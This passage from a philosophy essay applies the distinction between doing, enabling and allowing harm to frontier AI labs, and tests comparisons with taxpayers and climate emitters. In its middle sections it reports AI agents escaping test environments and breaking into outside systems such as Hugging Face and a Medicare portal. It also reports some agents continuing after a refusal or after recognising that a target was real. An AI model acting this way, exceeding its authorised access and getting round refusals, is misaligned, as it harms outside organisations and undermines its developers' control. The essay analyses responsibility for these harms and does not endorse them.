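| Quinn and Bennett | doing | doing | doing |
| McMahan | doing | doing | allowing |
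| Woollard | allowing | doing | allowing |

### Enabling as a third category

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put all three cases in a third category, enabling harm. A person enables harm, on their view, when something she did was relevant to it but no complete causal process connects her action with the harm. They argue that morality can require us to sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. Others accept a third category but rank it differently. Matthew Hanser thinks that preventing someone from being saved is morally equivalent to allowing harm, unless the resources that person needed belonged to somebody else. Timothy Hall thinks it matters most who had a right to the resources.

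Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Øverland (2014) studied how ordinary people think about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found that people treat removing a barrier as conceptually and morally distinct from both doing and allowing. This supports the claim that the third category belongs to common sense, though it doesn't show that common sense is right. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2008) give a reason for caution, because they found that people's moral judgement of an action affects whether they call it doing or allowing. If we call something doing because we already think it wrong, the label can't explain why it is wrong.

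It is also unclear how much the middle category should include. Jonathan Schaffer has observed that in many guns, pulling the trigger works by removing a barrier that holds the mechanism back. Nobody thinks this means that a murderer who fires such a gun merely enables harm. So a defender of the category has to say which gaps in a causal process matter, and the physics of the process doesn't determine which ones do.

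A person can also enable harm by supplying someone else with the means to do it. Quinn suggested that the constraint on doing harm might not cover remote harms more directly traceable to somebody else's wrongdoing. Foot wrote that having someone killed is not strictly killing him but "seems just the same morally speaking". MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, agree with her and describe an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing he will use them against innocent civilians. The trader should refuse, even though a less scrupulous competitor would make the sale. They conclude that harm can count as mine in the relevant sense even when another person's choice completes it. The case doesn't fully support that conclusion, because if enabling harm is itself harder to justify than allowing it, the trader should refuse whether or not selling the weapons counts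 as doing harm.

### Harm that the agent has already set going

Suppose that this morning I put poison in a teapot from which a man will drink this afternoon. Jason Hanna argues that if I now fail to warn him, this is neither an ordinary case of allowing harm nor an ordinary case of doing it. If I can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, it seems that I must warn him, although I should normally save five people rather than one. So failing to warn him is worse than merely letting a stranger die. But suppose instead that five people are about to drink the tea, and I can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious man on a narrow road. It seems that I may not do so, even though killing five people is worse than killing one. So failing to warn them isn't equivalent to killing them now.

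Ingmar Persson thinks these judgements are hard to justify. If only what I do now matters, this morning's poisoning should make no difference. If the point is to avoid becoming a killer, my concern looks self-indulgent, because other people's victims matter just as much as mine. But the poisoner's special duty can come from the man's complaint against her rather than from concern for her moral record. He has this complaint against nobody else, and she can still remove the ground for it. Charlotte Unruh points out that such cases are common where effects take a long time to appear, as when we decide whether to limit the climate change that our past emissions will cause.

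### Why it might matter

Foot answered that doing harm violates negative rights, which are rights against interference, whereas allowing harm violates at most positive rights, which are rights to help. She thought negative rights were stronger, but she supported this mainly with examples. Someone who doubts the doctrine could reply that negative rights only seem stronger because we already assume that killing is worse than letting die.

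Quinn tried to explain why negative rights are stronger than positive rights. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. He would have no real say over what happened to his body, which would belong to the community to use as it thought best. Howard-Snyder objected that other ways of ranking rights would also give people some say. For example, we could give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. That would be absurd, but Quinn doesn't explain why giving priority to negative rights is better.

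Woollard's notion of imposition fills this gap. I impose on you causally when a chain of substantial facts leads from my conduct to an unwanted effect on something of yours. Your needs impose on me normatively when morality requires me to put my body or belongings at your service. A car isn't really mine if other people may take it apart whenever that would be useful, or if I must check whether anybody needs it more before I drive to work. So for anything to belong to us, including our bodies, we need both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow some harm. Woollard thinks we must still make substantial sacrifices in the rare emergencies we meet in person, and small regular ones to relieve poverty, since neither takes away our control over our lives.

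This is probably the best defence of the doctrine, since a single idea supports both the constraint and the permission. It assumes that our bodies belong to us in a sense that can override other people's greater needs, which some critics would deny. Liu's *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (2012) offers a defence that even a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, could accept. A killing involves the loss of a life, the loss of the victim's authority over that life, and an unjust interference with that authority. Letting someone die involves only the two losses, so it takes more good to justify a killing. Liu leaves open whether killing one innocent person is harder to justify than letting five die, so the view is weaker than many defenders of the doctrine want.

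### The case against

James Rachels (1975) made the best-known attack on the distinction. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones intends to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and watches him die. The two cases are supposed to be otherwise the same, and Smith seems no worse than Jones. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that most killings are worse only because of things that usually go with them, such as worse motives.

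Some philosophers deny that the cases are equivalent. Frances Kamm thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the child back to life, we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones. Not everyone will share this intuition. A simpler worry is that both men are so malicious that we can't notice a smaller difference between them.

Kagan also rejects the doctrine but thinks Rachels's method is flawed because it assumes that each morally relevant factor adds or subtracts the same amount in every case. Factors may combine in other ways. If they multiply, for instance, a factor can make no difference in one case and a large difference in another. Someone could also find another matched pair in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die, and the same reasoning would then prove the opposite conclusion.

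Quinn gives a further reason to resist Rachels's conclusion. The police need less justification than a private citizen to enter your home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen. So one act can be easier to justify than another and still be no less bad when it is unjustified. Smith and Jones both lacked any justification, so what they did may be equally bad even if killing normally takes more justification than letting die.

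A consequentialist can attack the doctrine without matched cases. If someone would have lived had I behaved differently, she will ask why it matters to him how my behaviour led to his death. Experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman may help her explain away our intuitions. The two psychologists asked people to choose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same certain outcome as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. Perhaps we think killing is worse because we see it as a loss and letting die as the absence of a gain. Kamm replies with a case where everyone starts out healthy. Poisonous snakes will soon reach a town, and I can get five people to the antidote in time only by driving over someone who is blocking the road. All six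 stand to lose their lives, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one.

Denying that doing harm is worse than allowing it also has implications that are hard to accept. Foot observed that we think murdering someone for the price of a winter coat is worse than buying the coat with money we might have given to Oxfam. If the two are morally equivalent, then either we may kill to protect our personal projects or we must give them up whenever we could save a life. Many consequentialists accept something close to the second.

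### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people who believe in the doctrine face a demand at least as extreme. When you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a tiny change in timing is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. If you affect enough people's days, someone will exist who otherwise would not. That person will cause some accidents, prevent others, and affect who else is born. In time your trip may lead to thousands or even millions of deaths, and prevent about as many.

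The argument needs two asymmetries, the doctrine itself and the claim that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that doing a harm counts as −2, allowing it counts as −1, and an equal benefit counts as 1 whether you provide it or allow it. Each remote effect is as likely to be a harm as a benefit. If you drive, the expected value of each effect is ½(−2) + ½(1) = −½. If you sit at home and allow such effects, it is ½(−1) + ½(1) = 0. Over millions of these effects, driving has such a large negative expected value that no benefit from the groceries could justify the trip. On this argument, you should therefore do as little as possible.

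The result would be different if providing a benefit counted as 2, since driving would then also be worth 0. MacAskill and Mogensen rule this out with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. You should obviously let the five be saved, so providing a benefit yourself can't matter much more than allowing it.

It is hard to say how unlikely an effect must be before we may ignore it, which is a problem for the reply that we needn't consider effects we can't foresee. A chance small enough to ignore when an act could kill one person may be far too large when it could kill a million. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) instead suggests limiting the constraint to harms that we intend or use as a means, which would exclude the remote effects of shopping. As the post admits, this would not explain why it is wrong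 to drive over one person on the way to rescuing five, since the driver doesn't intend that death either.

To avoid paralysis, MacAskill and Mogensen themselves suggest devoting one's life to improving the very long-term future, because only benefits on that scale could compensate for so many remote harms. A forum post, *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, objects that this fails even on their own terms, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes vast future suffering more likely, and the argument gives harms extra weight.

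The same post offers a more promising reply. You cut in front of Eric in traffic, not knowing that he is on his way to rob a bank, and he robs it a few minutes later than he would have. You changed the robbery, but you didn't harm its victims. Perhaps your trip to the supermarket likewise changes which accidents happen without making accidents more likely.

*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) generalises this thought by restricting the constraint to behaviour that increases someone's risk of harm, judged at the time of acting. For any particular person, your trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent a harm as to cause one. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar proposal using the example of an ambulance that can't brake for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to more deaths among its passengers. Everyone in the town might be safer overall with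 this ambulance, yet it still seems wrong to use it. But the ambulance predictably exposes pedestrians to a specific danger, even if it protects them from others, and the trip to the supermarket doesn't. If that difference is enough, we can go shopping without giving up the constraint, but this reply doesn't excuse someone who knowingly makes a particular kind of harm more likely.

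## Which parts of a frontier lab's work count as doing harm

"Racing" covers several kinds of conduct. A lab that keeps pace with its rivals trains and runs new models, releases them to customers, and protects them well or badly against theft. It also makes other labs hurry, decides how much to spend on safety research, and mostly leaves its rivals' projects alone. The critic's second premise, that a racing lab creates a risk of serious harm to other people, describes some of this conduct much better than the rest.

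### When a lab's own model harms outsiders

The clearest cases come from 2026, when several labs found that models they were training or testing had got into other organisations' computers. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face from a research environment that should have contained them. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. California sued the company in November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, whose security team then spent two weeks repairing the damage. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

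A month before that attack, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, after the portal refused its requests. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister was angrier, partly because OpenAI did not tell his government until 10 September.

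Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched 141,006 test runs for similar incidents of its own. It found six runs in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three outside organisations in total. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing company that supplied the test environment, both wrongly believed that the environment had no internet connection. In the most serious incident the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful code that the model had put online.

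In each case the lab started the run, alone or with a partner, and the people affected had no part in it. This is doing harm on Philippa Foot's account, because the lab began the sequence of events that ended in the intrusion. It is also doing harm on Warren Quinn's account, because the lab's most direct contribution was an action, setting the agents to work. It meets Jonathan Bennett's test for doing harm, since nearly anything else OpenAI could have done with its computers that week would not have affected Hugging Face. It also meets Fiona Woollard's, because the chain from the launch of the agents to the break-in consists of things that happened rather than things that failed to happen.

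Failing to take a precaution doesn't turn an action into an omission. A driver who forgets to brake and hits a pedestrian has still done harm. The same reasoning applies to a lab that failed to contain its agents, though the lab might reply that its real fault was an omission. Anthropic calls its own incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment.

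OpenAI also had chances to stop. According to Infobae's summary of the lawsuit, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the company assumed the activity was a normal part of the test. After an outage on 4 July it repaired its systems, and three days later it started testing again. Any account of doing and allowing would count restarting as an action. Quinn might also count letting the agents run after the alert as an action, because OpenAI kept them running to get the results, just as the passenger doesn't stop the train because she wants it to carry her on.

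OpenAI said of the Australian incident that its models "took actions we did not intend", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent in the attack on his company. They are probably right, but the driver did harm without intending to hit anyone. Intention matters more in criminal law. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies were trying to hack anybody.

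Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack affects how much we should blame it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called its models' behaviour unexpected. OpenAI's own technical report weakens its position by acknowledging several warning signs the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

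### Whether the model is an intervening agent

If I leave a ladder in my garden and a burglar climbs it to reach my neighbour's window, the burglar does the harm and I at most enable it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended this reasoning in *Causation in the Law* (1959), arguing that we usually stop tracing a harm backwards when we reach a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who meant to cause it. A lab could say that an autonomous model is like the burglar, because the model chose how to carry out the task the lab set and nobody at the lab chose the break-in.

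For some of Anthropic's runs, this objection fails because the model's choice wasn't informed. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. If a film director hands an actor a gun and tells him it is loaded with blanks, she can't point to his free choice when somebody is shot, even if she believed what she told him. But this answer doesn't cover the four runs against one of the organisations, in which Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real and the attack went on. It also doesn't cover the Medicare agent, which carried on after the portal had refused it.

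In these cases we have to ask whether the model can take over responsibility from the lab. If it can't, nobody else is responsible for the harm, and the model's planning is just a complicated part of how the run caused the damage. Ryan Calo, a law professor, warns in The Indian Express's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* that the law could produce "victims without perpetrators". We would get the same result in ethics if we treated a model as enough of an agent to relieve the lab of responsibility, but not enough of one to be responsible itself.

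Even if the model is a responsible agent, it is much less independent of the lab than the burglar is of me. I didn't form the burglar's character, send him out that night or give him a job that he could finish by breaking in. The lab did the equivalent of all three. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, the founder of a security company, says that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, a tool or a password. He thinks much of what looks like autonomy is a model filling in what its instructions left out.

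The objection would be stronger if a model understood a clear prohibition, could easily have obeyed it and broke it to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it found no sign that a model did this kind of goal-seeking in its six runs. OpenAI's agents are a harder case because they acted together on a scale nobody had asked for, but they too were trying to do well on tasks OpenAI had set.

### A tiger, a careless worker and a gun

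Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, compared the labs to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone, but he knew it could. The comparison suits the testing of experimental models because the owner brings a danger close to other people for his own purposes, and the animal can't share the blame. Common law traditionally holds the keeper of a wild animal liable for the harm it does, even if he was careful. But the agents were doing jobs for the labs, whereas a tiger doesn't work for its owner.

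A careless employee is therefore a closer match for the Medicare agent, which overstepped while doing research for OpenAI. Employers usually have to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, sometimes even when they had forbidden the act. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, made a similar point about AI at a panel reported in Keith (2026), *Panel*, saying that lawyers are coming for the company, not the model. Legal liability doesn't show that the employer did the harm herself, since the law may only be deciding who should pay. The employee is also a person who could have behaved better, so some of the blame belongs to him. If a model can't be blamed for anything, the lab can't shift any of the blame to it.

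A lab is comparable to a gun seller only when someone else decides how to use its model. No customer was involved in the incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face. The legal experts in The Indian Express similarly argue that a reckless user can hardly be blamed when an agent hacks a company during its developer's own tests.

Sometimes a customer gives an agent an innocent task and the agent harms an outsider. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was in roughly this position. Live Science reports that in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs, agents built by OpenAI or Anthropic took real-world actions it had not authorized. The institute chose the tasks and started the runs, but the labs had made the models. Such cases are more like a crash caused by defective brakes than a shooting. The driver and the manufacturer can both do harm to the pedestrian,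 and neither can blame someone who meant to hit him. Their shares of the blame depend on what each knew about the brakes.

### Releasing a model and losing one

When a lab releases a model and a user turns it against someone, the lab enables the harm, in the sense used here, by supplying the means for a harm that the user completes. Selling access is an action, which suggests doing harm on Quinn's test, unless his possible exception for remote harms applies. But on Bennett's test, the lab merely allows the harm if other labs already sell models that would have given the user the same help, because most of what the lab could have done would have ended in the same harm. Bennett's test makes the same mistake about an assassin with a second assassin standing by.

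Some harms from a released model don't involve misuse. At least eight American states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by November, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and the alleged harms include dangerous medical advice as well as coaching people to hurt others. Unlike someone who asks for help with an attack, a woman who follows bad advice about her medicine doesn't know she is doing anything harmful, and she is the one who gets hurt. If the allegation is true, the lab is like a pharmacist who hands her the wrong pills, which is much closer to doing harm than to selling a gun. Florida's suit also mixes the two kinds of harm. The Associated Press reported that it accuses OpenAI of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while hiding serious risks, and its counts include negligence, strict liability and public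 nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026).

The gun comparison also makes labs that sell access seem less involved than they are. Once a shop has sold a gun, it plays no further part in what happens. But when a customer uses a model through a lab's website, the lab's computers generate each answer, and the lab can refuse the request or close the account. A chemist who mixes whatever her customers ask for would be a better comparison.

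A lab that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives up control over it. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and alter it. Legal experts think this makes it harder to hold the developer liable, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, has said that people who lawfully create something shouldn't be punished for what a criminal later makes of it. Other people's later choices make the lab's contribution more remote, but the lab chose to give up control. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability can't reach AI agents that have no owner, but even those agents run on weights that somebody trained and then either released or lost.

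A lab whose weights are stolen differs from one that publishes them, because it didn't want anyone else to have them. If we look only at its failure to guard them, Foot and Quinn would say that it allowed the harm, because the thief began the sequence and the lab's most direct contribution was an inaction. But the lab also made the weights. A man who keeps explosives in an unlocked shed enables whatever a thief does with them. He had a duty to lock the door, and a passer-by who noticed it open did not, though either could have shut it. For a similar reason, Jason Hanna's poisoner has a special duty to warn the man she has put in danger.

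The public evidence on this risk concerns weak security rather than stolen weights. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) relays a Reuters investigation in which five people familiar with the company said that employees had warned executives and the board about security, including overly broad access to internal documents. OpenAI replied that its shared code store does not contain the weights and that its most sensitive projects have separate systems. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reports that an unauthorised group gained access to a restricted Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, through an outside supplier in April. Using a model without permission is different from copying its weights, but the incident suggests that a lab's security depends partly on its suppliers.

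### Hurrying a rival, neglecting research and standing by

A lab that advances the frontier can speed up its rivals in two ways. It may give them ideas, by publishing research or just by showing that something is possible. This supplies part of the means, so it counts as enabling if a rival goes on to do harm. It may also give them a reason to hurry. Axios quotes Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, who compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Amodei likewise blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes the dangers of AI worse.

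Giving someone a reason to hurry connects us less closely to the harm they do than giving them the means to do it. Suppose a baker cuts her prices and a competitor responds by using contaminated flour. We would say he poisoned his customers, and most of us would not say she enabled him to. On Foot's account he started a new sequence of events, and on Quinn's the harm traces more directly to his wrongdoing than to her prices. Our judgement of her might change if she knew that he always cut corners when he was losing money, but she still wouldn't have poisoned anyone.

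But labs are badly placed to use this argument. The level-playing-field defence assumes that competition puts a lab under too much pressure for us to expect it to hold back alone. If so, each lab puts the same pressure on the others. Director A can't say that B's racing left her little choice and also that B's response to her own racing was entirely up to B. Either the pressure is weak and she could have resisted it, or it is strong and she bears some responsibility for what it makes B do.

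On all the main accounts, a lab that spends too little on safety research that would help everyone is allowing harm rather than doing it. If the lab doesn't fund a method that other companies could use to detect deception in their models, it fails to stop harms those companies might do, but its conduct is not part of the sequence that leads to those harms. The lab is in the same situation as the taxpayer and can reasonably ask whether others are paying too.

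But "safety research" can also mean making sure that your own model is safe to run. A lab that saves money by testing its model less before running it is like a surgeon who infects her patients because she doesn't wash her hands. It can't claim that it has only allowed harm by withholding a contribution, as a surgeon who doesn't donate to medical research could. Neglecting research into problems that a lab's existing models have already caused lies somewhere between doing and allowing harm, because the lab is failing to fix a danger that it created.

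A lab that doesn't resist a rival's dangerous project is also allowing harm rather than doing it, because the rival starts the sequence and carries it through. The lab may still sometimes have a duty to warn the public, give evidence to a legislature or offer to help the rival fix a fault. But if it imposes a danger of its own by racing, it is doing more than allowing harm, even if it describes the racing as a way of resisting less careful developers, as labs sometimes do. It is then more like the driver who pushes the boulder towards Charlie to get the passengers in his own car to hospital. The doctrine makes that harder to justify than letting the passengers die.

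### Runs that harm no one

One might object that almost all of a lab's work harms nobody, and that the catastrophe the critic fears has not happened. A training run is computation in a data centre and usually produces a new model. Six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. Amodei himself said that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

Much of this is right. A run that harms nobody does not count as doing harm, however reckless it was. For these runs the critic has to argue that exposing people to the danger is wrong, which *Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it* considers. She also shouldn't exaggerate the harm so far. California says that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are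 the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. By 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), though some of that activity was more like spam than break-ins.

But small harms to other people's property still count. Hugging Face's staff lost two weeks of work to a test they had not agreed to join. Woollard's defence of the constraint on doing harm covers people's belongings as well as their bodies.

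Judging the runs one at a time is also misleading, because a lab decides on a whole programme of runs, and a programme can be likely to harm someone even when each run in it is very unlikely to. Anthropic found three separate incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. If each further run carried that chance independently, another 50,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one more incident (1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^50,000). This calculation is only illustrative, because a single misunderstanding lay behind all three incidents and Anthropic has since set out to prevent it from happening again.

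The danger extends beyond tests of hacking ability to training, which can now involve an agent with access to the outside world. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) summarises the company's finding that its models had misbehaved online during training as well as evaluation.

We can say whether a lab would be doing or enabling the harm in a catastrophe before it happens. Amodei fears a swarm about as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable. If a lab's own swarm took over the internet during a test, the lab would have done that harm in the same sense that OpenAI harmed Hugging Face. If a terrorist used a released model to make a weapon, the lab would have enabled the harm.

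### How much of racing the second premise covers

| Conduct | Doing | Enabling | Allowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training or running a model that harms outsiders | Yes, on all the main accounts | Only if the model counts as an independent agent | No |
| Releasing a model that users misuse | On Quinn's basic test, though he may exempt remote harms | Yes, the best description | On Bennett's test, if rivals offer the same help |
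| Letting a thief take the weights | No | Yes, because the lab made and kept the hazard | On Foot's and Quinn's accounts, if we look only at the failure to guard |
| Advancing the frontier so that rivals speed up | No | Yes for ideas, doubtful for competitive pressure | No |
| Spending too little on shared safety research | No | No | Yes |
| Not resisting a rival's dangerous project | No | No | Yes |

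The second premise clearly covers the first row of the table. It also covers releasing models and guarding them badly, since the lab creates the hazard in both cases, though it shares responsibility with whoever misuses the model. It covers only part of what a lab does to its rivals by moving ahead. It doesn't cover the last two rows, so a lab that says it will pay for shared research when others do is in much the same position as the supporter of higher taxes.

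This leaves a gap in the critic's argument, because a lab could in principle train models as fast as its rivals and still keep every agent contained. It would then do little harm to outsiders of the kind that came to light in 2026, although it would still put pressure on its rivals. So the premise counts most directly against running models that a lab can't control, and against racing only to the extent that racing leads labs to run them.

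California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that the state's lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint, but it strengthens the critic's argument. If no major lab can yet reliably control its most capable models, a lab that keeps building and running more capable ones at full speed exposes outsiders to models it can't reliably control.

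## Where the tax and climate comparisons fail and where they hold

People compared AI development with paying for public services well before the labs' appeals of 2026. In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders asked labs to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4. Tim Juvshik replied in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* (2023) that good intentions would not be enough. Everyone in a city gains from a subway, but each resident does best if only the others pay for it. Similarly, he argued, if some AI companies paused, others could carry on, get ahead, and still benefit from safer AI. He called climate change a "particularly close parallel", because neither greenhouse gases nor the dangers of AI stay in the country that produces them.

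Juvshik was arguing for enforceable rules, and the comparison supports them well, but it is weaker support for a lab that wants to race until there are rules. A passenger who dodges her fare costs the subway a little money but doesn't endanger anybody, while one who brings fireworks on board endangers the people sitting next to her whether or not everyone has paid.

### The taxpayer who doesn't pay extra

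Suppose a teacher votes for higher taxes to fund a hospital, loses the vote, and keeps paying only what she owes. A patient dies because the hospital can't afford his treatment. On Foot's account, the teacher at most allowed his death, since his illness began the sequence and she could only have helped to stop it. Quinn's test gives the same result because her contribution was an inaction. So does Bennett's, because almost anything else she might have done that year would have left the patient untreated. The result is also the same on Woollard's account, because the missing payment is something that didn't happen.

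The teacher isn't a free rider either, since nobody else is paying extra. Thomas Nagel defended people like her in 1975, in a review of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He thought the state could acceptably tax people to support the poor even though it would be unreasonable to insist that they give the same amount voluntarily. One reason was that a volunteer has no assurance that others will give too. Another was that repeatedly deciding to part with large sums takes more willpower than can be expected of most people.

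Nagel's view is plausible for aid but sounds very odd for harm. The state may force a company to stop poisoning a well, but we would also think it reasonable to expect the company to stop before the state forces it to.

### Whether the taxpayer does harm after all

Thomas Pogge would say this description of the teacher is too kind. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he argues that rich countries harm the global poor as well as failing to help them, because they impose rules of trade and finance that foreseeably keep people in poverty when a feasible alternative would not. For example, anyone who seizes power in a country can sell its oil, and foreign buyers treat the sale as valid. The money helps him stay in power, and the prospect of getting it encourages others to attempt coups. Pogge thinks citizens of rich democracies share responsibility for such rules because their governments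 uphold the rules in the citizens' name.

Whether the present rules harm the poor depends on the baseline. Pogge compares these rules with a feasible set that would secure everyone's basic human rights. His critics compare how the poor fare now with how they fared in the past, or with how they would fare without shared rules. By those comparisons, the present rules may not harm them.

Even if Pogge is right, the teacher contributes to the harm as a citizen of a country that upholds bad rules, and paying extra tax wouldn't end her part in it. The money might even help her government enforce those rules. To meet the negative duty Pogge gives her, she would have to work for better rules or help protect the people who suffer under the present ones, not pay more tax than she owes.

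Liam Murphy and Nagel challenge the idea that the teacher is keeping her own money. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), they argue that income before tax has no independent moral standing. Nobody could earn a modern salary without courts, contracts and a currency, which all depend on a state that collects taxes. So we have to judge a tax by whether the whole system of property and taxation is just, not by how much the tax takes from what people already owned.

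On Woollard's view, ownership can make the difference between doing and allowing harm, as it did with the jumper's net. Suppose a just system would tax the teacher £2,000 more and spend it on the hospital. If that £2,000 already belonged to the patient, spending it on a holiday would be rather like taking his net. But Murphy and Nagel think the law creates property rights, and no law has given the patient a right to this money. If they are right, the teacher can't complain that a higher tax would rob her, but she also doesn't rob the patient by spending the money on a holiday.

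So neither challenge shows that the teacher harms anyone merely by not paying extra. Even if one did, it wouldn't justify a lab in waiting. If keeping the money harmed the patient, we should conclude that the teacher may not wait for a new tax law, rather than that a lab may wait for a new AI law.

The tax comparison holds when a lab pays too little towards shared safety research. It fails when a lab trains and runs models it can't reliably control, because the people those models endanger would have been safer if the lab had done nothing.

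### Whether one drive harms anyone

Climate is a harder case for the critic because an emitter acts. When someone drives for pleasure, her car burns petrol and emits carbon dioxide, which traps heat. On Foot's account, she starts this sequence, and on Quinn's, her contribution is an action. If her emissions harm anyone, she does that harm, so the distinction between doing and allowing can't by itself separate her from a lab.

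Walter Sinnott-Armstrong denies that a Sunday drive in a sport utility vehicle, taken just for fun, harms anyone. *It's Not My Fault* (Sinnott-Armstrong 2005) considers the moral principles that might forbid such a drive and concludes that none of them can be defended. He objects to the principle against causing harm because the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, since the planet would warm without it and would not warm if it were the only drive anyone took. We also cannot trace any particular flood or heat wave to it. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong 2018) defends the same conclusion for "reasonable amounts" of emissions.

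But Sinnott-Armstrong also argued that governments have a duty to fight climate change and that citizens should press them to do it. He thought it better to enjoy the drive while campaigning for a law against it than to stay at home and do nothing political. This is the closest the climate literature comes to the level-playing-field defence.

John Nolt's 2011 estimate supports the opposite conclusion. He supposed that climate change would cause the suffering or death of two billion people over the next thousand years, and he put the average American's share of responsibility at about one two-billionth. Nolt treats this as equivalent to responsibility for the suffering or death of one person, as *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (Kawall 2011) explains. Avram Hiller divided the result further and concluded that a Sunday drive is morally equivalent to ruining someone's afternoon.

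These figures are averages, found by dividing a very uncertain total by the number of emitters, so they don't show that any particular American's emissions kill somebody. John Broome's much lower estimate in *Climate Matters* (2012) is about six months of life lost in total from a lifetime of emissions. But Nolt and Broome both deny that the figure is zero, and they seem right. If no emission made any difference, it would be hard to explain how all of them together warm the planet. *The reply that a rival would create the same danger* returns to harms that would have happened anyway.

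Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. He regards this as an injustice to the people who bear it. Broome (2024), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, holds that justice alone determines what individuals should do about climate change, while governments should also aim to make the world better. On this view, an individual must immediately stop emitting or cancel the effect of her emissions, whatever her neighbours do.

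Not everyone accepts such a strict duty. *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All Things Considered* argues that individuals have at best a duty to minimise injustice, not a duty to do none, so an emitter might do better to spend her money preventing something worse. According to *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, Broome's argument implies that too many acts are wrong and fits badly with his defence of offsetting. In an abstract on his page *Climate Change*, Garrett Cullity prefers to base the case against emitting on the harm that emitters do collectively.

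No resolution of these disputes would justify a lab in waiting for rules that bind its rivals. If Broome is right, emitters must not wait for a law, so a lab that compares itself to emitters who do is comparing itself to wrongdoers. If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, the Sunday driver may wait, but only because her drive harms nobody, whereas a lab whose agents have broken into another company's systems has harmed someone.

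### Whether a lab could cancel the risk it adds

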